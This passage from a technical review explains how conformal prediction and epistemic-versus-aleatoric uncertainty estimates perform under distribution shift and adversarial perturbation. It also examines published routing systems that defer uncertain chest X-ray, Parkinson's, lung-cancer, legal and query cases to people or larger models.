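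Intervals based on disagreement within a five-network ensemble needed more simulations than the new method on five of the six datasets. Estimating uncertainty accurately is therefore a different goal from producing intervals that save simulations.

### Why coverage is least secure on unfamiliar inputs

Calibration measures how wrong the model is on cases like those in the calibration set. Epistemic uncertainty matters most on inputs unlike those cases, for which the calibration set contains few or no relevant errors. In the earlier example with 5 per cent unfamiliar cases, coverage was 94.7 per cent on familiar cases and practically zero on the rest. If the unfamiliar share rises to half after deployment, overall coverage falls from 90 to about 47 per cent, although the model and threshold have not changed.

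In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) measured the effect of such a change on predictions of how readily molecules dissolve in fat. They trained a model on molecules with some scaffolds (core structures), tested it on molecules with new ones, and calibrated its intervals in two ways.

| Calibration molecules | Coverage, 90% target | Mean interval width |
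|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds from the training data | 84.1% | 2.67 |
| New scaffolds | 90.4% | 3.08 |

The model and the test molecules were the same in both rows, so the calibration data caused the difference. Restoring coverage took about 430 labelled molecules with new scaffolds, which a chemist may not have at the start of a project. But on a second task, predicting whether molecules enter the brain, coverage stayed above 90 per cent with either calibration set.

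The same change also broke a selection guarantee. The researchers used conformal p-values to select molecules likely to exceed a target value, with a limit of 20 per cent on the expected share of wrong selections. When they calibrated on the training scaffolds, 30.3 per cent of the selections were wrong.

### Weighted calibration

If the developer knows how the inputs have changed, weighting the calibration cases can restore coverage. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each case the weight

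w(x) = density of x among new inputs / density of x among calibration inputs

and take the threshold from the weighted scores. Suppose the calibration set has 900 clear photographs and 100 foggy ones, with errors as in the earlier fog example, but half of the new photographs are foggy. The ordinary threshold is about 1.93 metres, which covers only 71 per cent of the new cases. Weighting each clear photograph by 0.56 and each foggy one by 5 raises the threshold to about 3.85 metres and restores 90 per cent coverage.

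The threshold now depends heavily on the 100 foggy photographs, so it is less stable. The effective number of calibration cases, commonly calculated as (Σw)² / Σw², is 360 instead of 1,000. In Tibshirani and colleagues' experiment on aircraft wing noise, a change in the inputs reduced coverage from 90.2 to 82.2 per cent. Weighting with the true ratio raised it to 90.8 per cent, but coverage varied more between trials.

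The method works only if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, every kind of new input could have appeared in the calibration data, and the developer knows the density ratio or can estimate it well from unlabelled inputs. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) proves that using an estimated ratio reduces guaranteed coverage by at most the estimate's average absolute error over the calibration distribution. An average error of 0.1 could therefore reduce a 90 per cent guarantee to 80 per cent.

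Rare inputs are difficult because the new case's own weight also counts, as if its score were infinite. Suppose a disease appears in one of every 10,000 calibration scans but in one of every 50 new scans, so each scan showing it has a weight of 200. If none of 1,000 calibration scans shows the disease, a new scan that does holds about 17 per cent of the total weight. That is more than the 10 per cent allowed for errors, so the prediction set contains every possible diagnosis. Such a set is appropriate when data are missing, but assigning the weight requires knowing that the scan belongs to the rare group.

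Weighted calibration also guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, studies coverage for a single calibration set and runs the method at a stricter level so that the guarantee holds with high probability. In one example, the ratio is about 21 for a rare group and 0.99 for everyone else. Bounds that use the largest ratio treat the whole calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller.

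### Adaptive calibration

Adaptive conformal inference needs no knowledge of how the data have changed, but it needs the true answer after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the working error rate δ_t after every case:

δ_(t+1) = δ_t + γ(δ − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 otherwise. With a target of δ = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. One miss and nine successes cancel out, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 10 per cent whatever the data.

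The guarantee is slow to take effect. With those settings, the average miss rate is certain to be within about 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 1.8 points after 10,000. The guarantee also applies only to the average over time, so a system could miss every unfamiliar case and still meet the target by missing fewer familiar ones. In Gibbs and Candès's tests on stock-market volatility, a fixed threshold lost coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed near its target.

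Routing makes the required feedback hard to get. The hospital learns the specialists' answers for the scans that the model passed on, but the correct answers for the scans that the model handled itself may arrive late or never. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies late answers and points out that the key issue is whether the feedback is still informative when it arrives. A hospital could also send specialists a random sample of the scans that the model answered, but that would use some of the time that routing was supposed to save.

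### Can an evidential warning fill the gap?

An evidential network outputs vacuity with every prediction, so it can flag inputs without the density ratio or the true answer. If unfamiliar inputs get high vacuity, the system can route them elsewhere before a bad prediction set does harm.

Conformal calibration can guarantee a limit on this warning's false alarms. If the developer sets the alarm threshold just above the vacuity of 95 per cent of calibration cases, the rank argument limits false alarms to about 5 per cent of familiar cases. The calibration cases don't need labels. There is no such guarantee for the share of unfamiliar cases that the alarm misses, because the calibration set does not contain them.

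That share determines the coverage on answered cases. Suppose half of 1,000 new cases are unfamiliar, and prediction sets cover 90 per cent of the familiar cases that the system answers but none of the unfamiliar ones. If the alarm catches 90 per cent of the unfamiliar cases, coverage on answered cases is about 81 per cent. If it catches 30 per cent, coverage is about 52 per cent. A developer cannot assume the higher figure, because earlier results ranged from good detection on CIFAR-10 to networks that assigned lower uncertainty to unfamiliar medical images than to familiar ones. Adding a conformal step does not solve the problem. Shihab and colleagues used one and still lost coverage on a new kind of protein data.

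Interval width does not reliably indicate that an input is unfamiliar. In a fat solubility experiment, Srivastava and Kassetty compared the width of each interval with the molecule's novelty and with the variation in outcomes among similar training molecules. Width had a rank correlation of 0.31 with this variation and 0.18 with novelty. After they controlled for the variation, the correlation with novelty was only 0.07, even though the model's errors followed novelty more closely. Outcomes also tend to vary more among the training molecules most similar to a novel molecule, so the two influences are hard to separate completely.

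### Keeping coverage under attack

Adversarial changes can raise a network's evidence as well as change its answer, so an evidential warning may fail at the same time as the prediction set. Robust conformal methods assume that the attacker can move an input by at most a distance r, so the original input lies within r of the altered one. If the method keeps every label that would be in the prediction set for at least one input within that distance, the new set contains the original set and has at least the same coverage.

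Checking every input within a distance r is impossible, so practical methods bound how much the nonconformity score can change. One option is a network whose score can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input. The system then keeps every label with a score up to q + Lr instead of the usual threshold q. Suppose the score is one minus a label's probability, q is 0.7 and Lr is 0.1. Labels with probabilities of 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22 have scores of 0.50, 0.72 and 0.78, so the ordinary set contains only the first label and the robust set contains all three.

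*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) also offers a way to keep the smaller sets. It calculates, for all attack sizes at once, how far their coverage could fall. In the example, an attack can raise the true label's score by at most 0.1, so any case with a clean score of 0.6 or less remains covered. If 82 per cent of cases meet that condition, coverage under attack is at least 82 per cent.

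Smoothing methods work with ordinary networks. They add random noise to many copies of the input and use the resulting scores to bound the effect an attack could have had. Earlier versions needed about 10,000 copies per input to keep the prediction sets reasonably small. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, get smaller sets with about 150 copies on CIFAR-10. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the number to one, which would bring the computation close to an evidential network's.

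*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial training made prediction sets smaller. It also shows how the strength of attacks on the calibration cases affects coverage under later attacks. A developer can therefore calibrate on attacked inputs to keep coverage within a chosen range.

These guarantees hold only for changes up to size r. Robust sets do not protect against changed data such as a clear photograph of an unknown disease, which is not a slightly altered version of a familiar scan. They also guarantee coverage across all cases together, not among the attacked cases that a router accepts. If the router answers only when the set has one label, the larger robust sets also lead to more referrals, and an attacker who cannot cause a wrong answer may still be able to overload the specialists.

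## What have routing systems in high-stakes settings shown?

Published routing systems have a lower error rate on the cases they answer than they would if they answered every case, but there is little evidence that separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is responsible. Any useful confidence score lowers the error rate on the remaining cases when a system defers those with the lowest confidence. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps only if it selects better cases to defer than a single score would, or leads to better actions on those cases.

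Three medical systems combine several uncertainty signals. *CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that accepts or escalates a model's answer on each of 14 possible findings in a chest X-ray. *SGC-RML* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that assesses Parkinson's disease from sensor and clinical data. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRUECAM, which distinguishes two subtypes of lung cancer on tissue slides.

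| Task | Passed on | Error if the model answers everything | Error on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 8.7% | 9.2% | 4.3% |
| Parkinson's disease | 38.2% | 29.6% | 22.8% |
| Lung cancer subtype | about 17% | about 16% | about 5% |

Li and colleagues report that wrong accepted answers made up 3.9 per cent of all cases. The system accepted 91.3 per cent of answers, so 4.3 per cent of accepted answers were wrong, which is the figure in the table. All three tests used stored cases, and none of the three systems contains an evidential network.

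### Several signals in one risk score

The chest X-ray system uses five image classifiers with different designs. For each finding, it calculates the classifiers' average probability, the entropy of that average (total uncertainty), the average of their entropies (aleatoric) and the variance of their probabilities (epistemic). A fifth number measures how far the image's brightness and texture lie from those of the training images. A small network uses the five numbers to estimate the chance of error. Conformal risk control then sets a threshold for each finding, which aims to keep accepted wrong answers to at most 5 per cent of all cases.

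These systems respond to every uncertainty signal by escalating the case. An ambiguous X-ray and an unfamiliar one therefore go to the same reviewer, so separating the two types of uncertainty can help only by improving error prediction.

Li and colleagues compared their router with simpler ones that accepted about the same share of answers. The full system accepted wrong answers in 3.9 per cent of all cases, compared with 4.5 per cent for a router using the classifiers' highest probability and 6.5 per cent for one using only their disagreement. The full system met the 5 per cent limit on 13 of the 14 findings, compared with seven for the highest-probability router.

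This advantage may not come from the split, because the researchers matched the routers only on the overall share of answers accepted. The full system accepted nearly every answer about enlarged hearts, where the error rate of 3.8 per cent was already below the limit. It could therefore escalate more answers about infiltration (an abnormal density in the lung), where the classifiers were wrong in 21.9 per cent of cases. Routing by the single probability cut errors on enlarged hearts to 1.5 per cent but left them at 7.4 per cent on infiltration. A fairer baseline would give the single probability its own error-predicting network and a calibrated threshold for each finding.

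The researchers also removed one signal at a time and retrained the error-predicting networks.

| Signal removed | Answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3 |
| Average probability | 85.1 |
| Variance of the probabilities (epistemic) | 88.2 |
| Distance from the training images | 90.0 |
| Average entropy (aleatoric) | 90.3 |
| Entropy of the average (total) | 90.4 |

Removing the entropy of the average probability lowered the share accepted by 0.9 points (last row), even though it took away no information, since that entropy can be computed from the average probability. The 1.0-point drop from removing the aleatoric estimate is therefore weak evidence that this estimate helps.

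Removing the variance had a larger effect, raising escalations from 8.7 to 11.8 per cent. But the network could still recover mutual information, another epistemic estimate, from the two entropies. Measuring what the split contributes would require removing the variance and the average entropy together.

The router helped much more when Li and colleagues attached it to MedRAX, an AI agent for chest X-rays whose language model otherwise decides when to escalate. On a second collection of X-rays, the agent alone accepted 65.6 per cent of answers, and about a third of those were wrong. With the router, it accepted 68.4 per cent, and about one in 15 of those was wrong, although three of the 12 findings still exceeded the limit. This is good evidence that a calibrated router works better than the agent's own judgement, but the comparison did not include a calibrated single score.

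### A different action for each signal

Wei and colleagues come closer to matching the action to the cause of the uncertainty. They tested their router on smartwatch recordings from 419 people, whom the model classified as healthy, having Parkinson's disease or having a related disorder. The router makes three checks in a fixed order.

| Check | Action | Share of people | Accuracy of the model's answers |
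|---|---|---|---|
| Recording poor or incomplete | Record again | 15.5% | 60.0% |
| Input unlike the training data | Refer | 14.3% | 53.3% |
| Prediction too uncertain | Abstain | 8.4% | 68.6% |
| No problem found | Answer | 61.8% | 77.2% |

The scheme is plausible under the cost rule for choosing actions, because a new recording can remove noise that more training data cannot. But the test measured only how accurate the withheld answers would have been. Nobody made a second recording or asked a clinician to assess the referred people, so the results do not show that each action suits the cases assigned to it.

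The shares also depend heavily on the router's design. The router treats a recording as poor if its quality would place it among the worst 20 per cent of validation recordings, and an input as unfamiliar if it is more unusual than 85 per cent of them. These cut-offs do not estimate how many people would benefit from each action. The referral rule on this dataset also used a threshold on predictive uncertainty, so the actions correspond to causes less closely than in the general scheme.

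Wei and colleagues plotted the error rate against the share of people who received an answer. The router's result lay on this curve rather than below it, and they conclude that the router does not improve accuracy at the same share. Any benefit from using separate signals would therefore have to come from the actions, which the study did not test.

### Ambiguous tissue and unfamiliar slides

TRUECAM handles ambiguity and unfamiliarity with separate components. To handle unfamiliar images, its classifier limits how similarly the network can represent different images and replaces the usual last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty rises with distance from the training images. To handle ambiguous tissue, another component divides each slide into small tiles and discards those that resemble tissue found about equally in both cancer subtypes. In one network, this removed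 two thirds of the training tiles. Conformal prediction then produces a set of one or two subtypes, and cases with two go to a pathologist.

The original network misclassified 14 of 89 test patients. With a 95 per cent coverage target, TRUECAM abstained on about 15 and misclassified fewer than four. The marginal coverage guarantee alone limits wrong single answers to about 5 per cent of all patients for any classifier.

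A better classifier can meet the same limit with fewer abstentions. At a 99 per cent target, before ambiguous tiles were removed, Zhang and colleagues' distance-aware network gave 23.4 per cent more correct single answers than a conformal dropout network on the internal test data, and 83.7 per cent more on data from another source. It was also the more accurate classifier, so better uncertainty estimates explain at most part of the difference.

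The most direct test of a separate epistemic signal used 218 slides of normal lung tissue, which has neither cancer subtype. Zhang and colleagues compared how well the class probabilities and the distance-aware uncertainty detected these slides. The table gives the chance that each method scores a random normal slide as more unusual than a random cancer slide.

| Underlying image model | Class probabilities (%) | Distance-aware uncertainty (%) |
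|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, trained for this task | 96.0 | 91.0 |
| UNI, a general pathology model | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| CONCH, a general pathology model | 85.4 | 99.3 |

The separate signal helped greatly with CONCH but did worse than the ordinary probabilities with Inception-v3. For each model, Zhang and colleagues then used whichever score had better detected the normal slides, a choice a hospital cannot make for kinds of slide it has not yet seen.

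When half of the slides were normal tissue, coverage of the Inception-v3 version fell to 47.7 per cent, because a normal slide has no correct subtype. Flagging 98 per cent of the normal slides raised coverage to 93.1 per cent, but it also excluded 13.1 per cent of the cancer slides. If pathologists had to review those slides too, their workload would be considerably higher than from the abstentions alone. An added conformal risk control step kept coverage close to 95 per cent for various mixtures of slides by abstaining more often.

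### What clinicians did with evidential scores

Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, used evidential networks, but without routing or a conformal step. They trained ensembles of five networks on 1,655 brain scans from 788 patients to outline meningiomas, the most common primary brain tumours. For each voxel, every network outputs evidence for and against tumour. The system samples from the resulting distributions to get a 95 per cent interval for the tumour's volume.

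On 68 test scans from 43 patients, the intervals from an ensemble of mixed designs contained the reference volume 93 per cent of the time. On 353 patients from another hospital, this fell to 72.8 per cent. Intervals from Monte Carlo dropout contained it at most 72 per cent of the time at the first hospital and 20.7 per cent at the second. The second hospital's scans were preprocessed differently, which may explain part of the decline. Conformal calibration on labelled scans from the second hospital could have corrected average coverage there.

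The study's split differs from the usual definitions. Its "epistemic-like" part is the variance of the five networks' mean probabilities, and its "aleatoric-like" part is the average variance of each network's second-order distribution. In an evidential network, that second variance also reflects epistemic uncertainty. If all five networks give a voxel on a blurred tumour edge the parameters (51, 51), the voxel is as likely to be tumour as not. The variance of the outcome is then 0.25, nearly all of it aleatoric, but the study's aleatoric-like part is only 0.0024 and its epistemic-like part is zero.

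Clinicians did not act on any of these scores. Neuroradiologists corrected the reference outlines and rated the difficulty of the scans. Intervals tended to be wider for scans they rated as difficult, but the difference was not statistically significant. Guennoun and colleagues plotted tumour volumes over time for four patients to show how intervals could help distinguish growth from measurement error, but left the effect on clinical decisions to future work. They consider one combined interval more practical in the clinic than separate epistemic and aleatoric estimates, and describe their split as primarily illustrative.

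### How far one calibrated score can go

A language-model cascade shows when a single score is enough, although its task is not high-stakes. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) uses 75,000 stored photo-search queries, from which a model has to extract details such as the camera and lens. A small model answers first. The router measures the average gap between the probabilities of the small model's two most likely tokens and converts it into a probability of error. If that probability is too high, the router passes the query to a model three times as large.

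Kotte tuned each method to the same overall accuracy and measured cost in units of one small-model answer. The calibrated score cost 2.08 per query, against 2.18 for a conformal threshold, 2.31 for entropy and 3.02 for always using the large model. The conformal baseline used the same token gap without the conversion. Since the conversion never reverses the order of two queries, it can't improve the ranking, so the calibrated score's advantage over this baseline must come from where each method placed its threshold.

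The published costs imply that about 53 per cent of queries went to the large model. They leave out the small model's computation on those queries, although the router needs the small model's answer to calculate the score. Including that computation raises the cost to about 2.6 and cuts the saving from 31 to about 13 per cent. The calibrated score still has the lowest cost of the routing methods. Kotte reports the accuracy of the whole cascade but no separate error rate for the queries that stayed with the small model.

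The large model was almost as accurate on the queries it received as on all queries, scoring 0.928 and 0.932 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that the first model's confidence is enough to decide which cases to pass on when the expert is equally reliable on every case. A specialist may be less reliable on a blurred scan. None of the medical studies measured how accurate an expert was on the cases passed on, so their results don't establish whether the systems needed more than one score.

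Combining more uncertainty tools can also make a system worse. Saka, who works at a legal-AI company, tested this in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Language models scored each paragraph of a case's facts for how strongly it suggested a human-rights violation. The system then combined the scores using several methods, including Bayesian updating and Dempster–Shafer theory, the source of the vacuity measure used in evidential networks.

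On a balanced sample of 200 cases, GPT-5.5's direct prediction ranked a violation above a non-violation 85.1 per cent of the time, compared with 78.3 per cent for the combined system and 83.7 per cent for an average of scores based on word frequencies. The margins of error overlapped, so the main finding is that the combined system did not improve the ranking. Combining also more than doubled the calibration error, from 0.205 to 0.463 for GPT-5.5. Averaging the same paragraph scores did not have this effect.

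Saka attributes the damage to the Bayesian step, which assumed that 89.8 per cent of cases were violations when the sample contained 50 per cent. Under the published formula, each paragraph with a neutral score of 0.5 divides the odds of a violation by 8.8, and a typical case has 20 to 25 paragraphs. Dempster–Shafer combination did worse than chance on the cases where its confidence was highest, and Saka recommends removing it.

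The conformal step, which decided which cases needed a person, was the useful part. After Saka removed Dempster–Shafer combination, recalibrated the scores and set separate error limits for each outcome, the accuracy of automatic decisions rose from 85.9 to 96.8 per cent. Wrong automatic decisions fell from 3.8 to 0.5 per cent of all cases. These figures imply that the share of cases decided automatically also fell, from about 27 to about 16 per cent, so some of the improvement may come from passing more cases to people. For comparison, predicting a violation in all 1,000 cases of the full test set would be right 89.8 per cent of the time.

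### How people use prediction sets

A prediction set is useful only if it helps the person who receives it make better decisions. Saka cites Hullman and colleagues, who warn that giving reviewers prediction sets does not automatically improve their decisions, and Cresswell and colleagues, who found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage. Neither finding shows whether people would also benefit from knowing whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric.

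The benefit may also depend on the number of possible answers. When TRUECAM is unsure between two subtypes, its prediction set contains both, so the case is referred to the pathologist without the options being narrowed. Zhang and colleagues also tested the system on a task with 46 cancer types, where a set could rule out most of them, but they did not test it with pathologists making decisions.

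None of these studies is prospective, and none tests a router that joins an evidential network to conformal prediction. Wei, Zhang, Guennoun and their colleagues all call for studies in clinical use. Stored data can show which answers a system would have withheld, but not whether a second recording would have been better or how a specialist would have handled the extra work. Specialists would also see a different mix of cases. Ten of the 14 chest X-ray findings were 1.5 to 7 times as common among escalated cases as among all cases, and Li and colleagues did not measure how accurately radiologists would read the escalated mix.
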